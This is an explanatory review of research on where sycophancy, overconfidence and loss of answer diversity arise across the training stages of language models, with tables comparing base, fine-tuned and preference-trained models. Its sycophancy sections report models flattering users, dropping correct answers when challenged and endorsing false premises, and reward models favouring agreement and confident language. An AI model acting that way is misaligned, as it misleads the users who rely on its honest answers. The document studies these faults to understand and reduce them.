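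People discussing the two results considered several explanations for the difference, including the scoring method. The rerun averaged the probability that a model gave to the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues counted how often that answer was the more likely one. A model that gave the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question would score 55% by the first method and 100% by the second. But the blogger got similar results with the second method. Adding the words that Anthropic had used to introduce the model's answer raised GPT-3's agreement only to 56.7%.

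Another suspicion was that the models with zero steps of reinforcement learning were not true base models. In related work, Anthropic had started reinforcement learning from models trained with context distillation, which teaches a model to behave, without any prompt, as it would after reading a prompt that casts it as a helpful assistant. Such a model might have learned to play an agreeable assistant before reinforcement learning began. Perez replied that the models in the experiment had no such training. If that is right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models really did behave differently.

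Their pretraining data are the most likely reason, and newer base models show how much such data can matter. Yang and colleagues ran the opinion questions on three recent open base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All three agreed with the user between 71% and 72% of the time, far more often than the much larger GPT-3. The comparison is rough, since Yang and colleagues included philosophy and politics questions and used another model to judge the answers, but size clearly does not explain the difference.

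Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed such changes through pretraining. They tested 741 saved copies of models from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the path from one base model to one released model. Each test starts with a short account of someone's conduct, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write a moral verdict as if the model had given it, then have the user either contradict it or make a neutral remark. Their measure is the rate at which the model changes the verdict after the contradiction minus the rate after the neutral remark.

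In OLMo 3 7B, this difference was 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. It rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the next stage, when the developers added data containing instructions. K2-Horizon, another open model, gave way readily in the earliest copy tested. In Apertus 8B, the difference moved between 8 and 26 points during pretraining without a lasting trend, although the pretraining data also included some instruction-style text. It was 10 points in the finished base model, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 27. Instruction-style text therefore doesn't always have the same effect. But a base model is clearly not a neutral starting point, and two developers can get opposite results at zero steps without either making a mistake.

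### What preference models reward

Those experiments don't show what happens when training does optimize against a reward model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere first tested five assistants from three companies and found that all were sycophantic in several ways. For example, when the user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

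To test whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data according to 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or well written. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

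Next, they optimized answers against the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, and tracked three kinds of sycophancy. The feedback test measures whether a model praises an argument more when the user likes it. The answer test measures how much a user's suggestion changes a model's accuracy. The mimicry test measures how often a model repeats the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell as n rose to 32 in best-of-n sampling, but feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

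With the same reward model, mimicry fell under one method and rose under the other. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, and choosing the best of 32 answers is a light form of optimization that moves only 2.5 nats from the starting policy. The theory of amplification allows for such reversals because a reward model's effect on sycophancy also depends on the starting policy and the strength of optimization, so no single number can describe that effect.

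Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model directly on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the user's misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher in 45% of comparisons. To measure the effect of these errors, they generated 4,096 answers to each question from a model prompted to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a selector that always ranked truthful answers higher.

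Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training stages contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it away, but the sycophancy remained. Preference training can therefore be partly responsible for a fault even if it doesn't make the fault worse.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, found only a weak human preference for agreeable answers. The researchers graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers,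 and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries.

Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The choice of annotators and instructions may therefore matter more than any general human wish for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That conclusion reasonably describes the data, but a weak preference can have a strong effect after training. In the DPO experiments on length, training on preferred answers that were only 5% to 8% longer produced a model that wrote twice as much.

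### Three open pipelines, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues tested copies of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B from every major stage of training to measure what each stage adds. The table gives the results in percent for three tests: abandoning a correct answer under pushback, agreeing with the user on the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, and social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

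| Test | Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
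| Agrees with opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The average change across all nine rows was 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy in these models.

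The 92% figure somewhat overstates the case because it compares levels rather than added effects. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, which gives the lowest ratio, but the base model already scored 72.1%. Preference training contributed 7.2 of the 19.9 points that the two stages added, or more than a third. Fine-tuning still contributed more, and its share is larger in most other rows.

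The base models' high scores on the first test probably also include a good deal of plain instability, because Yang and colleagues do not subtract the verdict changes that a neutral remark would cause. Huang and Cai found that at the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, a neutral remark changed the planted verdict 46% of the time. The comparison between fine-tuned and preference-trained models is less affected.

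Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's activations that distinguishes sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Examples from fine-tuning and preference training scored about equally overall, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from fine-tuning.

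The amount of training data is a poor measure of its influence here. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate an answer, while preference training trains it on the difference between two answers, so a consistent difference can have a large effect even when neither answer looks sycophantic. In all three pipelines, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones.

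Preference training may also have influenced these models indirectly. Developers generated a sizable part of the fine-tuning data with other language models that had been through preference training. A student model that imitates a flattering teacher becomes more flattering during fine-tuning, even if the teacher learned to flatter from human preferences. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the teachers' developers have not published full training recipes.

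A model's average rate of sycophancy can also stay the same while the set of questions on which it gives way changes. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier copy of a model predicts which questions the released version will give way on, after allowing for answers that change without pressure. Their measure is 0 if the earlier copy adds nothing and 1 if it predicts the pattern perfectly. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, pretraining copies scored at most 0.15, the fine-tuned copy 0.53 and the copy after DPO 0.92. Later copies resemble the final model more, but the rise from 0.53 to 0.92 shows that DPO changed a large part of the pattern. A developer who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that preference training had not affected sycophancy.

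### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* offers another reason why studies disagree about the training stage at which sycophancy arises. It distinguishes between a model deferring to a claim that accompanies a question and a model backing down when a user objects to its answer. The researchers tested 13 model versions from five lineages, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

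The deference tests added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and varied who made the claim and how confidently. Every base model already shifted toward the claimed answer, and shifted more for a professor than for a stranger who was nearly always wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between sources, the same source had the larger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. Some of this deference comes from the answer being mentioned rather than from who recommends it, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor recommending it.

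When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in nearly every group of questions, and almost none where they had been most certain. Every version from a later training stage abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Even on the questions they had been most certain about, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

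Naming another answer had a stronger effect. The post-trained models followed a wrong suggestion on 12% to 52% of questions when it came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their own answer. Several abandoned high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. If these models were treating the user's disagreement as evidence, they should have abandoned high-confidence answers less often. Qwen2.5 Instruct did show this difference, so post-training does not necessarily remove the effect of confidence.

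This distinction reconciles some of the earlier results. Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues measured agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt, and found it in base models. Sharma and colleagues, among others, tested finished assistants by questioning their answers. The distinction also helps explain the findings of *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reports that base models generally give in much less to misleading hints and attributes most of this tendency to later training. Deference can exist in a base model and still grow during post-training, which widened the differences between strong and weak suggestions several times over in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

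But Huang and Cai found a less clean division between pretraining and post-training. In most of their lineages, both deference and giving way appeared before post-training began. Their models had to defend verdicts that the researchers had written, whereas *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* used correct answers that the models had chosen. A model may give up a verdict written for it more easily than an answer it chose. The two studies also used different questions and shared only some of their models, so nobody can yet say which difference matters most.

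Neither study found that preference training increases sycophancy in general. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* found that Tülu 3 gave in to an objection that gave no reasons most often after fine-tuning, and that preference training lowered the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose with each of fine-tuning, preference training and the last stage. Across 29 lineages, Huang and Cai found that sycophancy typically changed by 11 percentage points from base model to released model, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

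### A rise at the preference stage

One study does place the main increase at the preference stage and identifies what in the data caused it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. OLMo 3 7B gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. The rate then stayed about the same through RL on checkable tasks.

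Yang and colleagues tested the same model and found an increase of only 3.3 points. Their fine-tuned model already gave up 60.5% of its correct answers, so it had less room to get worse. This can't explain the whole difference, because DPO multiplied the odds of giving way by about 3.5 in Blank and colleagues' test and only 1.2 in Yang and colleagues'. Blank and colleagues used one-line challenges and asked for short answers, while Yang and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. Those rebuttals may have persuaded the fine-tuned model nearly as often as the DPO model.

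The cause was the choice of models that wrote the preference data. For half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers used answers from Qwen3-32B as preferred and answers from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. Blank and colleagues found that the larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. When they trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave up 35% of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

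They repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of models from three families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. The formula for DPO suggests why. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how much likelier the first model is than the second to write each answer. The student therefore learns whatever distinguishes the two teachers, including habits that the developers did not intend to reward.

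Someone reading the preference data would not have expected it to increase sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found none in which a model wrongly gave in to an objection. Preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user about equally often. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. Six other training objectives that contrast preferred and rejected answers increased sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers increased it less than half as much.

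This mechanism differs from the one in the theory of amplification, where labelers or a reward model favor agreement. It also explains part of the disagreement between pipelines. Three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues saw at the preference stage were in OLMo 3. For Tülu 3, a GPT model chose the better answer from a varied pool, and Blank and colleagues saw sycophancy fall slightly at the preference stage. When they replaced Tülu 3's data with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

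More preference data made the student more sycophantic, following a curve much like the one for learning the preferences themselves. The student needed at least 75,000 examples to reach the level of the released DPO model, but most of the remaining data made no difference. Larger models were often more sycophantic on this test, so a developer who pairs a larger teacher with the same weak teacher may pass on more sycophancy, even if the student stays the same size. A developer can avoid this by choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues recommend.

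### Stage and size together

Most of these comparisons of training stages used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They show that fine-tuning, pretraining data and the choice of teachers can all change how sycophantic a finished model is. A plot of finished models' sycophancy against their size combines all these influences, so an increase with size may not be due to preference training. The comparisons also do not show whether preference training adds more or less sycophancy in a model a hundred times larger.

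*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* includes a smaller test of size, which compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and of Qwen2.5 at four sizes from 7 to 72 billion. The influence of a plain "I think the answer is B" did not shrink with size. At both Llama 3.1 sizes, it multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly 7 to 55. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the influence was strongest at 32 and 72 billion parameters.

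The larger models distinguished better between sources. In both families, they gave a professor more weight relative to the user than the smaller models did. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct hardly discounted a claim from a source described as unreliable, while larger versions discounted it heavily in a chat format. Larger models may therefore be less easily misled by an unreliable source but no less likely to follow an ordinary user.

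This test compares base models with finished ones, so it cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of the stages around it. Its results by size cover only claims made alongside the question. Perez and colleagues varied both model size, up to 52 billion parameters, and the amount of reinforcement learning (RL), and found that RL added little effect. But their experiment used one company's models, one kind of sycophancy and preference data from 2022. Current developers use different teachers, more optimization and long periods of RL on checkable tasks.

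Researchers could now run a better test with open models. Copies of Tülu 3 from successive training stages exist at 70 billion parameters, and Huang and Cai have used them to predict where the finished model gives in. At 8 billion parameters, preference training changed Tülu 3's scores on the three tests by −5.8, +7.2 and −0.8 points. Repeating these measurements at 70 billion would show directly whether the added effect grows with model size, provided that the preference data and optimization strength were comparable.

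## Calibration before and after post-training

A model's calibration can improve without any change in its confidence. Expected calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it falls when an overconfident model gets more questions right. Suppose three models each state 95% confidence in every answer. Each model's answers then fall into one bin, so its calibration error is the difference between 95% and its accuracy.

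| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95% | 55% | 0.40 |
| Medium | 95% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

The large model has one-eighth of the small model's calibration error, but it is no better at recognizing its own mistakes. A plot of calibration error against size therefore can't show whether larger models have learned to express doubt.

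The results also depend on whether researchers read confidence from answer probabilities or ask the model to state it, because post-training can change one more than the other.

### Base models

In early work, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found no such trend on open-ended questions. They ran more than 650 experiments on mathematics and factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris. Base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly all well calibrated,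 including those with under 1 billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining works. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability to other answers would lower its prediction loss, so pretraining should already have made that correction. This requires the model to predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. A model can't do that when it has to work through a long calculation, and base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on mathematics.

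This argument doesn't depend on model size. It also gives no reason to expect good calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, because their objectives don't reward a model for matching its probabilities to how often it is right.

The multiple-choice results may differ because small models have trouble matching what they know to an answer letter. In either case, large base models are well calibrated, and post-training could make them less so.

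### What preference training adds

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it much less so. The comparison covered only one model, so it could not show whether the loss of calibration depends on model size.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared versions of Mistral 7B from different stages of training. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also been trained with DPO. This is the most direct evidence here that preference training itself harms calibration, though it comes from a single model size.

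Supervised fine-tuning can worsen calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that each post-training stage tested left OLMo 2 worse calibrated than its base model on trivia questions. It measured confidence as the average probability of an answer's tokens. That average can rise simply because a model's answers become more uniform in phrasing, which may be why fine-tuning looks worse in this test than in the Mistral comparison.

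*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models are a likely reason LLMs state too much confidence in their answers. The researchers took good and bad answers from a standard test set and made two copies of each, one with a stated confidence of at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10 and the other with at most 3. Reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, which acts as its own reward model, had the same bias.

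This bias may be weaker in larger reward models. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, the larger of two related reward models penalized expressions of uncertainty somewhat less than the smaller one.

Training against a biased reward model did not always increase calibration error. Leng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and tested its stated confidence on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. They write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in their figures for this model, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. It rose in 9 of 12 when they also asked the model to state its confidence in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so that the reward model could reward high confidence directly.

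On school math problems, calibration error can fall while confidence rises. When the model wrote out its reasoning, ordinary PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74%, and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 98.5% before training and 99.6% after.

### Overconfidence without preference training

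RL on checkable tasks also makes models more confident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%. To keep gains in accuracy from hiding the effect, they counted calibration error only in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. On math competition problems, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

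*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether making a model sycophantic would also damage its calibration. The reward came from a script, so this was not preference training. Qwen3-8B earned a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost a point for contradicting it, and received a bonus for confident language. Its calibration error on 1,000 exam questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 without this training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

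This result is weak evidence that sycophancy does not harm calibration. Training was short, and the 95% interval for the trained model's calibration error ran from 0.082 to 0.135, which is wide enough to allow for a moderate effect. The reward also depended on the words in the model's replies, while Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the model could have learned to sound surer without any change in those probabilities.

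### Base and post-trained models at two sizes

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and post-trained models at two sizes in each of three families. The table shows their calibration error on MMLU questions, with the post-trained models tested in their usual chat format. The first three columns of figures use answer probabilities. The last column shows how much error post-training added when the researchers asked for a percentage instead. All differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

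| Model | Base | Post-trained | Added | Wrong answers after training | Added, stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 21% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 27% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 17% | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 42% | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 26% | 0.16 |

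When confidence is measured by answer probabilities, post-training increased calibration error less for the larger model in every family. The larger models had lower calibration error after post-training mostly because they made fewer mistakes. Relative to their share of wrong answers, they were almost as overconfident as the smaller models. Calibration error divided by the share of wrong answers was 0.54 for the smaller Llama model and 0.53 for the larger one, 0.89 and 0.82 for Qwen3, and 1.01 and 0.96 for Gemma 3.

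When researchers asked the models for a percentage, post-training added more error to the larger model than to the smaller one in the Llama and Qwen3 families, and less only in Gemma 3. Two other ways of asking gave the same pattern. In these tests, the models rated each of the four options separately, so three-quarters of the answers they judged were wrong. Post-training raised the larger models' confidence in wrong options despite their greater knowledge.

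The chat format explains part of this overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own or as the user's. Models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. Between the smaller and larger models, this difference fell from 8 points to 2 in Llama but rose from 20 to 35 in Qwen3 and from 12 to 32 in Gemma 3.

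These comparisons measure the combined effect of all the training between the base model and the finished one. The studies that isolate preference training used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they can't show whether its contribution to overconfidence grows or shrinks with model size.

### Larger models make fewer mistakes at the same confidence

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions and state their confidence. Every model's median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both school science questions and TruthfulQA. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on the science questions rose from 34% to 92%, and calibration error fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose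 toward a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, also found little change with model size in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They had trained these models with on-policy distillation, which doesn't use preferences. In this method, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has access to extra information, such as a worked solution. The extra information justifies the copy's certainty, but the model learns to be equally certain without it. The model's average stated confidence ended up near 100% at every size.

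Zhang and colleagues call their finding a "scaling law of miscalibration", which suggests a growing problem, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks if confidence stays near 100% while accuracy rises. They also write that distillation makes overconfidence worse. In their detailed results for two models, however, distillation raised accuracy more than it raised confidence, so the gap narrowed in all eight comparisons. On science questions, for example, one form of distillation raised Qwen3-8B's confidence from 90% to 97% and its accuracy from 31% to 49%.

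These results could be good news, because larger models know more and the same overconfidence does less harm. They could also mean that training pushes confidence close to its maximum at every model size. Both readings can be true, and which one matters depends on what the user needs. A larger model will make fewer confident mistakes on a fixed set of questions, but the added scale helps much less when the user needs a warning about the mistakes that remain.

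Shen measured how useful such warnings are by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The smallest models scored around 50%, the same as guessing. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 66% on science questions and 63% on TruthfulQA, so size helped a little in that family. But Gemma 3 12B, which answered 89% of the science questions correctly, scored only 51%.

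The benefit of a larger model also shrinks if people use it for harder questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-8B model with a reward for accurate confidence, then tested it on two sets of math problems. Its success rate was 39% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was less than 10% lower. A model whose confidence falls this little on harder questions will be badly calibrated again once people ask it questions near the limit of its ability.

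Larger models therefore do have lower calibration error, but mostly because they are more accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about overconfident models. An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, and apart from this limit, they saw little relation between calibration error and capability.

Calibration figures for leading commercial models are scarce. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the published reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on science questions and found that almost all the models they compared were overconfident. Greater capability has not eliminated overconfidence, though these results don't show how much of it preference training added.

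### Recalibration at different sizes

A developer can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. This usually takes a few hundred questions with known answers and a rule for converting the original confidence c into a better one. Temperature scaling uses

new confidence = σ( log(c/(1 − c)) / T ),

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. However large T is, a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was right on only 22% of TruthfulQA questions, so temperature scaling could not bring its calibration error below about 0.28, and Shen measured exactly that.

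Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, which lets it move confidence below 50%. It lowered the same model's calibration error to 0.06. The figures show an improvement in 21 of 22 cases, though Shen writes that it helped in every case. The exception was the largest Qwen2.5 model on science questions, where calibration error rose from an already low 0.023 to 0.033.

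Recalibration reduces calibration error most in small models, but it has little practical use for them because Platt scaling never changes which answers a model is more confident in. If a model is right a quarter of the time and is no more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, after recalibration it will report about 25% confidence in every answer. Shen also looked for confidence thresholds above which a model could answer without human review, with statistical assurance that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, and all three involved Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

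Recalibration also works on larger models. *BAS* (2026) applied isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, to five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. On difficult factual questions, this typically cut calibration error from 60–90% to a few percent. But the correction depends on the kind of question. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shen found that the best T was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a rule fitted to one would fail on the other.

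To avoid using labeled questions, Tan and colleagues measure confidence as the probability the base model assigns to the post-trained model's answer. On trivia questions, this lowered calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. They report that the improvement holds at other model sizes. On a harder set of questions, calibration error stayed above 0.2 for all three models in their main test.

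Other methods change the training itself. Leng and colleagues retrained their reward models to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. When answering common-sense questions directly, a Llama 3 model trained against the corrected reward model had a calibration error of 0.12 instead of 0.17. They tested this only on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

In RL on checkable tasks, developers can subtract a penalty of (c − z)² from the reward, where c is the model's stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.40 on average if it always states 100%, and 0.24 if it states 60%, which is its best choice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model became overconfident when rewarded only for correctness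 but was well calibrated with rewards based on this penalty. *CALIBER* (2026) tested a related method, which gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration at 7 billion parameters and was among the best-calibrated methods at 30 billion.

Such rewards can lower calibration error without making confidence more informative. Wang and colleagues found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does, so a model that almost never expresses doubt has few chances to learn to do so. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the squared penalty, calibration error fell, but the model's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Fine-tuning the model first on examples with a wide range of confidence levels improved both calibration and this separation.

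Zhang and colleagues tested their remedy across the widest range of model sizes. During distillation, they replaced the informed copy's confidence with the model's actual success rate over several attempts at the same question. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence then rose with accuracy instead of staying near 100%. At least for distillation, the uniformly high confidence came from what the models had learned to imitate, and developers could change it at every size. Nobody has yet shown the same for preference training, and Zhang and colleagues list that as future work.

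## Diversity of answers before and after post-training

An overconfident model tends to repeat itself, because it puts almost all of its probability on one answer. Repetition does no harm on a question of fact if the answer is right, but it is a problem for a writer who wants several ideas for a story, a researcher who uses a model to simulate a population's survey answers, or a programmer who samples many solutions hoping that one works.

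### Kinds of diversity

Suppose we ask two models ten times each how to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Model A describes two methods, both correct, and words each explanation differently. Model B describes five methods, only one of which works, in nearly identical sentences. Model A's answers are more diverse in wording and include more correct methods, while model B's are more diverse in meaning. If every other company's model describes the same two methods as model A, a user learns no new methods by asking several models.

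Researchers measure diversity of wording by counting distinct words and short phrases. To measure diversity of meaning, they usually use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then average the distance between pairs of answers. Counting distinct correct solutions requires a way to check them, such as running a program on test inputs.

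The result also depends on which answers researchers compare. For example, if a model always gives the same joke for a given animal, ten requests for a joke about cats will show no diversity, but requests about ten different animals will show plenty.

### An early result on summaries

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a reward model, both in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. When summarizing Reddit posts, the preference-trained model gave much less diverse answers to the same prompt than the supervised one. By some measures, its summaries of different posts were also more alike. But it was better at summarizing news articles, which its training had not covered.

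Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity on their other task, general instruction following. The early evidence against preference training therefore comes mainly from one task and one model size.

### Where OLMo 3 loses its diversity

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the diversity of answers across 13 published versions of OLMo 3 7B. The versions form three lineages that start from the same base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested opinions.

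- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers fine-tuned them on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, then applied DPO and RL on checkable tasks.
- Instruct models answer directly. They start from the fine-tuned Think model and go through another round of fine-tuning on examples from a wider range of sources, then DPO and RL on checkable tasks.
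- RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL on checkable tasks.

The table shows how much diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL on checkable tasks | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

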